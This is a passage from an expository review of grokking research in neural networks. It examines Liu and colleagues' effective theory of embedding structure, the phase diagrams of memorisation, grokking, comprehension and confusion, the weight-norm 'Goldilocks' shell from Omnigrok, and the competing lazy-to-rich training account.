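As predicted, the number of steps that trained networks needed to reach an RQI above 0.95 (at least 67 of the 70 parallelograms) rose steeply as the training set shrank towards 40 per cent. Liu and colleagues stopped these runs after 10,000 steps, so a failed run could have had a λ₃ that was either zero or just small. One can use the theory, but not the phase labels, to distinguish these two cases for any given training set.

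The threshold applies to the structure of the embeddings, and accuracy can lag behind that structure. With 22 random training pairs, only about two-thirds of the other 33 pairs have the same sum as a trained pair. Even with perfectly spaced embeddings, the model would be unable to answer the remaining third.

A later paper from the same group is harder to reconcile with the figure of 40 per cent. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used the same addition model but trained only the decoder, holding the embeddings fixed at points along a path from a random arrangement to a perfect line. A line makes the decoder's job much easier, since the 55 pairs then land on just 19 points, so training should move the embeddings towards it. With 45 or 55 training pairs, the region of low training loss extended to the solution that generalises. With 25 or 35 it did not, and they concluded that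 such a network would never generalise. But 35 pairs is 64 per cent of the table, well above 40 per cent. They examined only one straight path between two arrangements, and real embeddings can take others, so the failure at 35 pairs may be due more to the choice of path than to the amount of data.

For the permutation group S₃, the six ways to rearrange three objects, Liu and colleagues found a threshold near 50 per cent of the 36 pairs. Order matters when combining permutations, so they replaced the embedding vectors with 3 × 3 matrices and multiplied them instead of adding. A parallelogram then means that two matrix products are equal. Deducing a new parallelogram takes three existing ones instead of two, which plausibly explains why the group needs a larger share of its table than addition does. The 50 per cent threshold comes from the fastest run at each training size and the one for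 addition comes from the median run, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

The 40 per cent figure depends on the range of numbers being added. By the same rough count, the numbers 0 to 19 require only about 21 per cent of their table, because the table grows faster than the number of embeddings it has to determine. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, found a boundary at 39 to 42 per cent in a small Transformer, this time on modular addition. The boundary moved little as the modulus grew, and their statistics favoured a real transition over a gradual change. The resemblance to the 2022 figure is probably a coincidence, since the 2022 theory gives no reason to expect a fixed percentage.

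### Where the index breaks down

Predicted accuracy closely matches measured accuracy for one-dimensional embeddings, but Liu and colleagues don't expect this to hold in many dimensions. The Transformer in their experiments had 256. Suppose the embeddings form a perfect line along one dimension and are random in all the others. The random dimensions make the sums E_i + E_j and E_m + E_n differ, so the RQI is close to zero, but a decoder that ignores those dimensions could still generalise perfectly.

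For S₃, the accuracy predicted from the networks' parallelograms was only a lower bound, which the networks often exceeded. Liu and colleagues infer that there must be another mechanism of generalisation that the RQI does not measure.

Modular addition is the most awkward case, because the parallelogram equations can't all hold unless all the embeddings are the same. Modulo 4, for example, the equations require equal steps from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 0. Since these four steps return to the starting point, they add up to zero, so each step must be zero.

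Networks instead learn a circle, which satisfies a weaker condition. Two points on a unit circle at angles α and β sum to a vector at angle (α + β)/2, or directly opposite, with length 2|cos((α − β)/2)|. For pairs with the same modular sum, these vectors therefore lie on one line through the centre, at different distances from the centre. A decoder can read the answer from the line alone. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that do this by identifying which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the average of the two embeddings.

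Liu and colleagues saw the problem and suggested defining distance in terms of the decoder, so that two points in the same slice would count as close. They didn't build this into the effective loss. The results on the threshold and on λ₃ therefore apply to ordinary addition in the simplified model, and extend to Transformers on modular tasks only by analogy.

### Whether structure causes generalisation

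Structure and generalisation could appear together without one causing the other, so experiments that change the embeddings provide better evidence. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, trained a feed-forward network on a quarter of the addition table modulo 113 and varied the encoding of the numbers. With one-hot inputs, which give each number its own coordinate and carry no information about order, the network grokked. With sine and cosine inputs, which place the numbers on circles, it fitted the training set and generalised at the same time. Binary digits also removed the sharp delay for addition but not for multiplication, which supports the idea that the structure has to suit the task.

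They then took the embeddings of a small network that had reached only 30 per cent test accuracy and used them to initialise an eight-layer Transformer. With these embeddings, the Transformer generalised with little delay and little need to memorise first. The whole procedure took about a fifth of the computing time of training the Transformer from scratch. The experiment doesn't explain how the small network learned its embeddings.

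The opposite intervention supports the same conclusion. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), freezing the embeddings at their random starting values suppressed grokking. This seems slightly at odds with the one-hot network, which eventually generalised although its inputs never changed. AlQuabeh, Bojković and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, noting that the first weight matrix acts as a learned embedding when the inputs are one-hot.

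The original Transformer also provides some evidence. Liu and colleagues kept only the first few principal components of its final embeddings, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The network still reached 99 per cent accuracy, so these few directions held nearly all the information needed for the task. Along the same directions, the random embeddings from before training already showed part of the final pattern. Training may therefore have strengthened a structure that was partly there by chance.

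### A theory without a decoder

The effective loss depends only on the embeddings and the training set. It can determine whether a given training set fixes a structure and roughly how fast that structure forms. It doesn't include the decoder learning rate or weight decay, so it predicts the same outcome at every point of a phase diagram that varies those two settings. It also can't explain the delay in grokking, because it gives a time for the structure to form but not for the model to fit the training set.

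Real decoders affect the structure of the embeddings. Liu and colleagues trained models on the numbers 0 to 3 with six training pairs, enough to produce all three parallelograms in an ideal model. When the decoder learned ten times faster than the embeddings, fewer parallelograms formed than when it learned ten times slower. In their larger tests with the numbers 0 to 9, most trained models were far from the ideal model.

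Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, put the decoder back in for the simplest case, two embeddings that should end up in the same place and a linear decoder that learns alongside them. Let c be the distance between the embeddings relative to its starting value, and a the strength with which the decoder responds to that distance. As training proceeds, both shrink, but the quantity

$$C=\frac{a^2}{2\eta_A}-\frac{c^2}{\eta_x}$$

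stays constant, where η_A is the learning rate of the decoder and η_x that of the embeddings. If C is positive, the distance reaches zero while the decoder is still sensitive to it, and the two embeddings merge. If C is negative, the decoder stops responding to the distance first. The pull between the embeddings then disappears and they stay apart for good, even though the network gives the right answer for both. Raising the decoder's learning rate makes C smaller, and so makes this second outcome more likely.

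## The competition between embeddings and decoder, and the 2022 phase diagrams

Two embeddings that should merge can therefore stay apart because the decoder learned too quickly. Liu and colleagues had already based their 2022 explanation of the four phases on this idea, which they describe as a competition between the embeddings and the decoder. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) summarizes their account in the same terms. The competition is figurative, since both parts of the network follow the gradient of the same loss. The outcome depends on which of them changes fast enough to reduce it.

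### The argument in four premises

1. The training loss moves the embeddings into order, so they stay roughly where they are once it is close to zero.
2. A decoder that learns fast and has enough capacity can bring the loss close to zero for almost any embeddings, including random ones.
3. A decoder with too little capacity can't fit the training set, whatever the embeddings.
4. Some settings lie between these extremes, and there the loss lasts long enough to put the embeddings in order.

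A fast, capable decoder thus leaves random embeddings as they are, which leads to memorisation, while a decoder that is too weak leads to confusion. The claim about capable decoders is the safest of the four. Power and colleagues' network fitted its training set even when they scrambled thousands of the answers, so fitting the set didn't require ordered embeddings.

The claim that the embeddings stop moving is less certain. For grokking to occur, some loss must remain after the network fits its training set, because otherwise the embeddings would never become ordered. The account therefore requires the remaining loss to be small enough to leave the embeddings disordered for a long time, but large enough to order them eventually.

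The other premises don't imply that there are settings between memorising and failing. As weight decay rises, a decoder could in principle go straight from one to the other. Only experiments can show that such settings exist, and the phase diagrams are the evidence that they do.

### What a linear decoder shows

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues work through the case of a linear decoder, Dec(x) = Ax + b. Take two training sums with the same answer y, such as 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, and call their inputs r and r′. The bias b learns the answer by itself, at a speed set by the decoder's learning rate η_A. Meanwhile, with η_x as the embedding learning rate, each input moves according to

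$$\frac{d\mathbf r}{dt}=\eta_x\,\mathbf A^T\left(e^{-2\eta_A t}\,\mathbf y-\mathbf A\mathbf r\right)$$

Liu and colleagues call the term with y an external force. It pushes the input towards a place where the decoder would give the right answer, and it decays as the bias learns that answer. Both inputs have the same answer, so the force on them is identical and cancels in the difference between them. The term with Ar, which they call the internal interaction, remains and pulls the two inputs together like a spring.

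Liu and colleagues compare the embeddings to particles and the decoder to an environment that exerts external forces on them. They expect weaker external forces to give better structure. Their derivation supports this only in part, because the external force does no harm to two sums with the same answer, and a faster decoder shortens the time it acts. The force could still disturb the order through sums with different answers, since each embedding takes part in several sums. The derivation doesn't cover that case.

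The competition appears instead in the equation for the decoder. With the midpoint of the two inputs at zero, it reads

$$\frac{d\mathbf A}{dt}=-2\eta_A\left[\gamma\mathbf A+(\mathbf A\mathbf r)\,\mathbf r^T\right]$$

where γ is the strength of weight decay on A. Any response to the difference between the inputs only adds error, so A shrinks as the decoder learns. The pull between the inputs depends on A and weakens with it.

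Liu and colleagues derive their effective loss by letting η_A go to zero, which removes the competition. If the decoder keeps learning, we can track the outcome with two numbers, a for the decoder's response and r for half the distance between the inputs. Without weight decay, a²/(2η_A) − r²/η_x stays constant. Baek and colleagues later used the same quantity, which they called C, but wrote it with the relative distance instead of the actual one.

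Suppose a and r both start at 1. With an embedding learning rate of 0.01 and a decoder learning rate of 0.001, the constant is 500 − 100 = 400, and the inputs merge. Swapping the two rates gives 50 − 1,000 = −950, and the inputs keep about 97 per cent of their separation. The 2022 experiment with the numbers 0 to 3 used the same two pairs of learning rates, and the slower decoder did produce more parallelograms.

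Weight decay on the decoder makes the inputs close less of the gap in this model, because γ also shrinks A. With equal learning rates and the same starting values, the inputs close 29 per cent of the gap without weight decay and less than a quarter when γ is 1. The model probably overstates this effect, since a real decoder has to distinguish many sums, so its response can't shrink to nothing. The model also doesn't help explain the confusion phase, because the bias alone can fit a single answer.

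### Measurements of the two speeds

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, looked for the two processes in trained networks. They split each network into an encoder and a readout, which is the last layer. They used both an MLP and a Transformer for each of three tasks: addition modulo 113, combining permutations of five objects, and finding the parity of three hidden bits.

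They measured the encoder by projecting its output onto random directions and counting how many they needed to keep the answers separable. This number fell gradually throughout training. Depending on the task and network, about 5 to 50 per cent of the fall on test data came before test accuracy began to rise. Updates to the readout favoured the training examples, most strongly around the time training accuracy reached its maximum. This bias faded as the network grokked and was much smaller in comparison runs that didn't grok.

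The results fit the idea of a fast decoder and slow embeddings, but they count against a strict reading of the first premise, because the encoder kept improving after the network had fitted its training set. The experiment also doesn't isolate the embeddings, because its encoder includes most of what Liu and colleagues called the decoder in 2022.

### The diagrams for the simplified model

For their main addition diagrams, Liu and colleagues embedded each symbol as a single number. One diagram, for the addition of numbers from 0 to 9, varies the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder, both from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻². A fast decoder with slow embeddings memorises. A very slow decoder with fast embeddings eventually generalises, but takes a long time. The best results come when the embeddings learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

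AlQuabeh and colleagues found a similar optimum in MLPs on four arithmetic tasks. Accuracy was best when the embeddings learned about ten times as fast as the other weights, and it was worse at smaller and larger ratios. But they attribute this to training batches that leave out some symbols. The embeddings of those symbols get no new information from the data, and a higher learning rate makes up for the missed updates. This explanation can't apply to a model that sees its whole training set at every step, so the agreement is better evidence for the optimal ratio than for competition between the embeddings and decoder.

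In the other three main diagrams, the embedding learning rate stays at 0.001 while the decoder's learning rate and weight decay vary. These diagrams cover addition as regression, addition as classification, and the permutation group S₃, with 24 of its 36 pairs in the training set. The decoder's learning rate again runs from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², and its weight decay runs from 0 to 10 or 20, with zero at the top of the diagram.

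With a fast decoder, weak weight decay leads to memorisation (top right corner) and strong weight decay leads to confusion (bottom right corner). Comprehension lies towards slower decoders, and grokking forms a strip between comprehension and memorisation. The layout is the same for all three tasks, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the loss function or on one particular operation.

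AdamW's update rule gives some idea of why strong weight decay leads to confusion. The gradient part of each step changes a weight by at most about the learning rate, while the pull towards zero grows with the weight. The two balance when the weight reaches about 1/λ, so a weight decay of λ = 10 keeps every weight below roughly 0.1. This limit is the same at every learning rate, so it can't by itself explain why confusion appears where the decoder's learning rate is high. But at a learning rate of 0.01, a single step can be a tenth of the largest possible weight, which may be too coarse for the decoder to settle on an answer.

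The phrase "between memorisation and confusion" fits these diagrams only loosely. With a fast decoder, increasing the weight decay moves the model from memorisation to confusion. But with little or no weight decay, slowing the decoder moves it from memorisation through grokking to comprehension, without reaching confusion. The simplified model can therefore generalise promptly without any weight decay.

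### The very slow decoder

The corner with a very slow decoder fits the account poorly, because the network generalises late without memorising first. Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ a decoder weight takes around 100,000 steps to change by 1. An embedding with a learning rate of 10⁻² can move that far in 100 steps. The embeddings may therefore be organised long before the decoder has learned which answer belongs to which point.

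So ordered embeddings are not enough for fast generalisation, and the competition doesn't cause the delay. Training accuracy also rises late in this case, unlike in grokking. The phase labels don't show the delay, because a run like this can still count as comprehension.

Slowing the decoder therefore remedies grokking only up to a point, and the total time to generalise is a better guide to good settings than the gap between the two accuracy curves.

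### Batch size and initial spread

Further sweeps kept the embedding learning rate at 0.001 and varied the decoder's from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², together with one other setting.

The least expected result came from varying the batch size. With a slow decoder, using all 45 training sums at every step led to comprehension, while small batches led to grokking. Liu and colleagues compare this to growing a crystal, which needs slow cooling rather than constant shaking. Power and colleagues had conjectured the opposite, that noise in training helps a network find a solution that generalises. AlQuabeh and colleagues' explanation may also apply, because a small batch leaves out some numbers and so slows their embeddings relative to the decoder. The result would then fit the competition between embeddings and decoder, but nobody seems to have separated this effect from the effect of noise.

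A smaller initial spread of the embeddings also helped. A large initial gap makes the constant a²/(2η_A) − r²/η_x negative, and the decoder then stops responding before the inputs have met. Liu and colleagues reason instead that particles close together are more likely to interact, as molecules do in ice. That explanation fits their linear model less well, because the attraction in the model grows with distance, like the pull of a spring. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* reports that in a different network, an MLP on addition modulo 53, the delay grew almost in proportion to the scale of all the initial weights.

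Weight decay on the embeddings made little difference in the simplified model.

### The Transformer

The Transformer grokked addition modulo 53 when its 256-dimensional embeddings and its decoder had the same training settings. For the phase diagram, Liu and colleagues varied only the decoder's learning rate, from about 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.04, and its weight decay, from about 0.01 to 30. The diagram again showed all four phases.

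The circle in the embeddings is the main evidence that the same kind of ordering happens here. Liu and colleagues also measured how many directions the embeddings spread over. With σ_i as the share of the variation along direction i, they computed

$$S=-\sum_i \sigma_i\log\sigma_i$$

and took e^S as the effective dimension, which equals k when the variation is spread evenly over k directions. Across 100 random seeds it rose until the network generalised and then fell sharply. It stayed in the tens, however, far above the two dimensions of a circle. Much of the variation in the embeddings was still outside the circle, and the decoder had to ignore it.

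Liu and colleagues acknowledge that weight decay affected the two models differently. Some weight decay sped up generalisation considerably in the Transformer, whereas the simplified model needed none. They suggest that the number of embedding dimensions is responsible, arguing that in a network with so many parameters, weight decay is necessary to push the decoder towards simplicity. They left testing this for further work.

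The number of parameters alone can't be the reason. In the further sweeps, the simplified model's decoder had about 46,600 parameters for 45 training sums, or roughly a thousand per sum. The dimension of the embeddings is a more promising explanation. On a line, random embeddings mix up sums with different answers, so a decoder has to switch back and forth between answers to memorise them. In 256 dimensions, random points lie far apart in many directions, so a decoder can give each one its own answer much more easily. Training the simplified model with 256-dimensional embeddings would test this directly, although the two experiments also differ in task and architecture.

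Later work confirms that weight decay matters for Transformers. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026), a one-layer Transformer trained on addition modulo 113 grokked in all five runs with weight decay and in none of the five without regularisation, where validation accuracy ended at about 31 per cent. In the linear derivation, however, weight decay only weakens the pull between embeddings, which should hinder generalisation. Some other effect of weight decay must outweigh this in the Transformer, and the 2022 theory doesn't include such an effect.

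### Dropout

Dropout in the decoder was the most effective remedy that Liu and colleagues tried on the Transformer. Once the network generalises in under 1,000 steps, grokking disappears by definition, because the gap between the two curves can't reach 1,000 steps. Total training time also fell, so the improvement was real.

The competition between embeddings and decoder offers a simple explanation for the effect of dropout. A decoder that memorises relies on particular units responding to particular sums, and dropout keeps switching some of those units off. Dropout is less disruptive to patterns shared by many sums.

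Other networks respond in a similar way:

- In *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), a small Transformer took about 24,000 passes through its training set to reach 99 per cent test accuracy on modular addition. Sending each input to one of several smaller subnetworks cut this to about 8,700, and a dropout rate of 0.3 was faster still.
- *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) used dropout in place of weight decay in Transformers. Test accuracy reached about 99.6 per cent at a rate of 0.2 and more than 99.95 per cent at 0.5.
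- *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) found that a rate of only 0.04 was enough to suppress grokking in a network that classified states of a simple magnet by their energy. At rates above about 0.05, training accuracy was lower at first, as one would expect if dropout hinders memorisation.

These results show that dropout works, but not why. According to *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Doshi and colleagues found that dropout keeps more of a network's units active, which is hard to describe as reducing the decoder's capacity. Not every method for improving generalisation helps, either. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which steers training towards flatter solutions, on the same Transformer without weight decay, and none of the 20 runs grokked.

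### Handwritten digits

The MNIST experiment showed that delayed generalisation can occur outside arithmetic. To get it, Liu and colleagues had to train on only 1,000 images instead of the usual 50,000 and multiply the initial weights by a constant, which was 9 in the run they plotted. The network was a three-layer MLP trained with AdamW and a squared-error loss.

An image has no embedding to look up, so it is unclear which part of this network is the decoder. The 2022 paper chose the last layer and varied its learning rate and the model's weight decay. It also lowered the validation threshold to 60 per cent, because the network never came close to perfect accuracy. A run could therefore count as comprehension while misclassifying up to 40 per cent of new digits.

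The diagram has all four phases, but the learning rate has the opposite effect from that in the simplified model. Confusion still lies at a high learning rate and strong weight decay, with comprehension next to it. But reducing both leads through grokking to memorisation, so memorisation occurs with a slow decoder, although the competition argument predicts that slowing the decoder should help.

Slow training is a more likely cause. Weight decay shrinks the oversized initial weights at a rate that depends on the learning rate, so lowering either the weight decay or the learning rate delays the change. This is consistent with the replication by Shabalin and colleagues, which reclassified this memorisation region as very late grokking. Memorisation also occurs at lower learning rates than grokking in the Transformer grid of Pracher and colleagues, so the arrangement isn't specific to images.

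The MNIST result may also not be grokking in the same sense. *Omnigrok* itself describes grokking on realistic data as relatively weak and the training as slightly non-standard. Chou and colleagues go further and call the MNIST case spurious. When they repeated the experiment with initial weights six times the usual size, the encoder's output became less useful for telling digits apart before test accuracy rose. Final test accuracy was only about 80 per cent. They compare this with nearly 98 per cent for a support vector machine, an older classification method, though the comparison is fair only if both were trained on the same 1,000 images.

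With normal initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay vanished. Chou and colleagues changed both settings together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. Their measurements suggest that the oversized weights first damaged the representation, which differs from useful structure forming slowly. The MNIST diagram therefore only weakly supports the account of competition between embeddings and decoder.

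### Is grokking a sign of bad tuning?

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that better settings can remove grokking is well supported for the networks they trained. Dropout removed the delay in the Transformer, training the decoder more slowly removed it in the simplified model, and using initial weights of normal size with more data removed it for MNIST.

Whether grokking counts as "badly tuned", however, depends on the starting point, because weight decay can either create grokking or remove it. An experimenter who starts in the memorisation region and adds weight decay reaches grokking first, which is an improvement. Manir and Rupa, citing Liu and colleagues, set weight decay to 1 because they needed it to produce grokking reliably.

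Good settings also don't guarantee grokking. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a network of about 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10, with 80 per cent of the addition table in the training set. The share of runs that grokked was 20 per cent without weight decay, 27 per cent at a weight decay of 0.01, 90 per cent at 0.1 and zero at 1, the standard choice for larger Transformers. Grokking was common only within a band of weight decay, and even at the best value tested, one run in ten failed, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

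For some tasks, tuning the learning rate makes no difference to whether a network groks. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* compared six arithmetic operations at six learning rates. The same four operations grokked at every rate, and the two more complex ones never did. Other settings or longer training might have changed that, but a badly tuned learning rate can't explain the difference between the operations. Liu and colleagues' verdict therefore holds better for the delay than for the ability to generalise. If a network already groks, some other settings would probably make it generalise sooner.

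### "Intelligence from starvation"

The comparison with evolution appears only in the abstract of the 2022 paper, with no supporting argument. It fits the Transformer fairly well, since weight decay and dropout both make memorisation harder, and too much weight decay prevents learning altogether.

The analogy with evolution fits the simplified model less well. That model generalises without weight decay as long as the decoder learns slowly enough, and a slow decoder has the same resources as a fast one. Evolution also selects among many competing organisms, whereas training adjusts a single network.

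A summary of the work from Liu and colleagues' institute extends the comparison to scarce training data, listing it with regularisation as a pressure towards compact rules. The 2022 theory implies the opposite, because with less data the structure forms more slowly or not at all.

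## The second Goldilocks zone: a shell of weight sizes

The account of competing embeddings and decoder did not explain why a Transformer needs weight decay when the simplified model does not. Later in 2022, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark proposed in *Omnigrok* that networks generalise best when the total size of their weights is within a certain range, and that weight decay brings a network whose weights are too large into that range. They also called this range a Goldilocks zone, but it is different from the one in the earlier paper, which was a range of training settings.

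A phase diagram represents a whole training run as a single point. In weight space, which has a coordinate for each weight, a point represents one network at one moment, so a run is a path. We call the Goldilocks range of weight sizes the weight-norm shell.

### Where the shell comes from

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights:

$$w=\sqrt{\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2+\dots+\theta_N^2}$$

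A network with the three weights 1, 2 and 2 has a norm of 3. All networks with the same norm lie on a sphere around the origin of weight space, and a range of norms forms a hollow shell. Random initial weights land very close to one sphere. For example, 10,000 weights drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost always have a norm between 9.8 and 10.2.

Fort and Scherlis (2018), in *The Goldilocks zone*, gave this name to a shell around the weight norm that standard initialisation produces. They defined the shell by the curvature of the loss at random, untrained points. Inside it, the loss curves upwards in the great majority of random directions. The strength of this effect did not correlate with accuracy, so they took it as a sign of a good starting point rather than a good end point, though they conjectured that the shell contains many of both.

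*Omnigrok* instead describes the shell as the region where networks generalise better than they do outside it. The closest support for this in Fort and Scherlis is an experiment that confined training to random low-dimensional surfaces at a fixed norm. Validation accuracy was good near the standard norm and fell at smaller and larger norms. But a network confined like this may fail to fit even its training set, so the experiment doesn't show that networks outside the shell memorise.

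### The L and the U

To look for memorisation directly, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark measured the reduced loss, which is the lowest training loss a network can reach at a given norm:

$$\tilde\ell_{\mathrm{train}}(w)=\min_{\lVert\theta\rVert=w}\ell_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta)$$

After each training step, they rescaled all the weights to restore the original norm, so training could change only the direction of the weight vector. The reduced test loss is the test loss of the network this procedure finds. Repeating the procedure at many norms gives two curves.

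The training curve is L-shaped. The loss starts high because a network with very small weights can't vary its output enough to fit the data, then falls until the weights are just large enough and stays near zero after that. The test curve is U-shaped. It falls with the training curve at first but rises again at large norms, where many different networks fit the training set and most of them perform badly on other examples. The bottom of the U is at the critical norm, w_c.

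In principle, the training curve can't rise again, because one can always add weight that has no effect. Similarly, if a network that generalises ignores the output of one unit, the weights feeding that unit can grow without changing any answer. Solutions that generalise can therefore exist at norms far above w_c, and the right arm of the U shows which solutions training tends to find there. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark call the U shape "empirically common rather than provably universal".

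A network that starts at twice the critical norm soon reaches a nearby solution that fits the training set, and the gradient of the loss almost vanishes. Without regularisation the network would stay there, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. The network moves through solutions that all fit the training set until it reaches the shell, and the test loss falls. If a network starts below the critical norm, its weights have to grow before it can fit the data. The training loss quickly increases them, and the network fits and generalises at about the same time.

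### How long the drift takes

Once the training loss is negligible, only weight decay changes the norm. With γ as its strength and w₀ as the initial norm,

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\gamma w\quad\Rightarrow\quad w(t)=w_0\,e^{-\gamma t}$$

Setting w(t) equal to w_c and solving for t gives the delay:

$$t\approx\frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

With AdamW, one training step advances t by the learning rate η, so the delay in steps is ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηγ).

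For a network that starts at twice the critical norm, the logarithm is 0.69. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the drift takes about 2,300 steps with γ = 1 and about 77,000 with γ = 0.03. If γ is below about 0.023, it takes more than 100,000 steps, and a run with the 2022 training budget would count as memorisation. Because the delay grows only logarithmically with the starting norm, starting at four times the critical norm instead of twice doubles the delay, as does halving the weight decay.

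The formula rests on several idealisations:

- The training loss exerts no force after the network has fitted its data, and weight decay is the only regularisation.
- The norm doesn't change while the network is fitting the data, so the drift starts from w₀.
- The direction of the weights adjusts at once to each new norm.
- The optimiser applies weight decay separately from the gradient, as AdamW does. Plain Adam with a penalty in the loss would rescale the pull and change the step counts.

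### Experiments outside arithmetic

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark first tried the idea on a teacher network and a student network, each with five inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and five outputs. The teacher had random weights, and the student had to learn to reproduce its outputs from 100 examples. An output counted as correct if its error was below 0.01. The training curve flattened and the test curve reached its lowest point at roughly the standard initial norm, consistent with the L and U shapes.

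They then trained students from two other starting norms for 100,000 steps each, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

| Initial norm | No weight decay | Weight decay of 0.03 | Weight decay of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the standard | Did not generalise | Grokked | Generalised sooner |
| Half the standard | Generalised fast | Generalised fast | Generalised fast |

In a finer sweep at twice the standard norm, the time to fit the training set didn't depend on weight decay, and the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it, as the formula predicts. The exact step counts are a weaker test, because the paper gives the optimiser only as "Adam".

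For MNIST, they measured the two curves for training sets of different sizes. A larger set widened the range of weight norms with low test error, which explains why they had to cut the training set to 1,000 images to get grokking at all. Below a certain size, no norm gave a low test error. The delay before the network generalised was inversely proportional to weight decay for values between about 0.1 and 1. With very little weight decay, the network generalised sooner than this relationship predicts, and they suspect that training itself has some regularising effect.

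The shell also depends on the loss function. Those runs used squared error. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the range of good norms was broader, and the initial weights had to be 100 times the standard size to produce a delay. At that size, test accuracy rose early to between 30 and 40 per cent, stayed there for a long time, then climbed to about 75 per cent, a milder effect than in arithmetic.

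The next task was to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. A recurrent network was trained on 1,000 reviews, with initial weights six times the standard size and a weight decay of 1. It fitted its training set within 100 steps and began to generalise at around step 1,000. A second run with standard initial weights generalised early, but it had no weight decay, so the comparison changes two settings at once.

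The last task was to predict how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electron cloud, using molecules from the QM9 database. With 200 training examples and initial weights three times the standard size, the test loss dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps. With standard weights there was no such delay. Neither run used weight decay, so the formula predicts that the first network would never generalise. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark infer that there was some implicit regularisation. The result supports a link between initial norm and delay, but can't support the claim that weight decay ends the delay.

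### Why ordered embeddings need smaller weights

Oversized initial weights can't be the whole explanation, because Transformers grok modular addition from a standard start. *Omnigrok* explains this by letting the critical norm depend on the embeddings:

$$w_c(\text{bad embeddings})>w_c(\text{good embeddings})$$

When the task is adding numbers from 0 to 9, for example, ordered embeddings give the decoder 19 distinct inputs instead of 55, so it needs a simpler function and smaller weights. A weight norm that suits random embeddings is therefore too large for ordered ones. In effect, the shell moves inwards as the embeddings improve, and a network that started inside it ends up outside.

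For MNIST digits, by contrast, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark gradually replaced the images with an ideal representation, in which every pixel had a value proportional to the digit, and found that neither the training loss nor the test loss changed much with the full training set. The raw images were already a good enough representation, so the shell barely moved, and a network with standard weights doesn't grok.

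As expected, the weight norm of a one-layer Transformer trained on addition modulo 113 rose while the network memorised, peaked, and then fell below its initial value as the network generalised. In a further run, the initial weights were reduced to 0.8 times the standard size and the norm was held there throughout. Training and test accuracy then rose together, which nearly eliminated grokking.

This experiment is probably the best piece of evidence in the paper, because it controls the norm directly in the task where grokking was discovered. Rescaling after every step undoes any uniform shrinking, so weight decay can't have helped this network. This narrows the claim, because a network apparently doesn't need a falling norm to generalise if its norm stays low from the start.

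The moving shell also helps explain delays longer than the simple formula predicts. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a network starting at ten times the critical norm should reach that norm after 2,300 steps. Manir and Rupa measured delays of 32,000 steps or more in Transformers with the same weight decay. Unless their learning rate was very low, something other than shrinking under weight decay alone must account for most of the delay.

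To describe what that might be, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark drew a map for the simplified model, with the logarithm of the decoder's norm on one axis and the disorder of the embeddings on the other. Weight decay first moves the network inwards through the region of low training loss. When the weights become too small to fit such disordered embeddings, the loss begins to push back. Part of that push orders the embeddings, and the network slides along the edge of the region until it generalises. If the embeddings and the decoder have the same learning rate, the total time in steps is

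$$t=\frac{L+h\tan\theta}{\eta\gamma}$$

Here L is ln(w₀/w_c), where w_c is the value for ordered embeddings, h is the disorder to remove, and θ is the angle between the edge and the norm axis. When the edge is shallow, the result is close to the simple formula. At 80 degrees, tan θ is 5.7, and removing the disorder can account for most of the delay. The edge was shallower with 55 training pairs than with 45, so more data should shorten the delay. They call this analysis a thought experiment because it assumes the embeddings travel in a straight line from random to ordered.

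The shell can explain part of the band of training settings. Without weight decay, the network stays outside the shell and memorises. With a little weight decay, it reaches the shell late, which is grokking. With more, it reaches the shell early enough for comprehension. Too much weight decay pushes the weight norm below what the network needs to fit its data, resulting in confusion.

A slow decoder gives the embeddings time to become ordered before it can memorise, which may be why the simplified model didn't need weight decay.

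### The case for lazy training

A side effect of large initial weights, called "lazy" training, could explain many of these results without a shell. In lazy training, the network's output can change a lot while its weights change little relative to their size, so the network behaves like a linear model built on its random initial features. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue that a network groks when it first fits its data in this way and learns useful features only later.

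They varied laziness independently of the weight norm by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A larger constant makes training lazier without changing the initial weights. They repeated the MNIST and teacher–student experiments from *Omnigrok* with the same oversized weights, and the delay disappeared when they made the constant small enough. In a two-layer network, doubling every initial weight had about the same effect as multiplying the output by four.

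They also found grokking in two cases where the weight norm grew while the test loss made its late fall. In one, a two-layer network with 100 hidden units learned addition modulo 23 from 90 per cent of the table, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. In the other, a network learned a quadratic function. *Omnigrok* predicts that a network which has to enlarge its weights generalises promptly, so these runs contradict it as a general explanation.

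Kumar and colleagues also warn that accuracy curves for regression can mislead, because they depend on where the experimenter sets the threshold. The teacher–student experiment has this weakness. If the threshold were 0.01, a test error that falls steadily from 0.02 to 0.005 would look like a sudden success.

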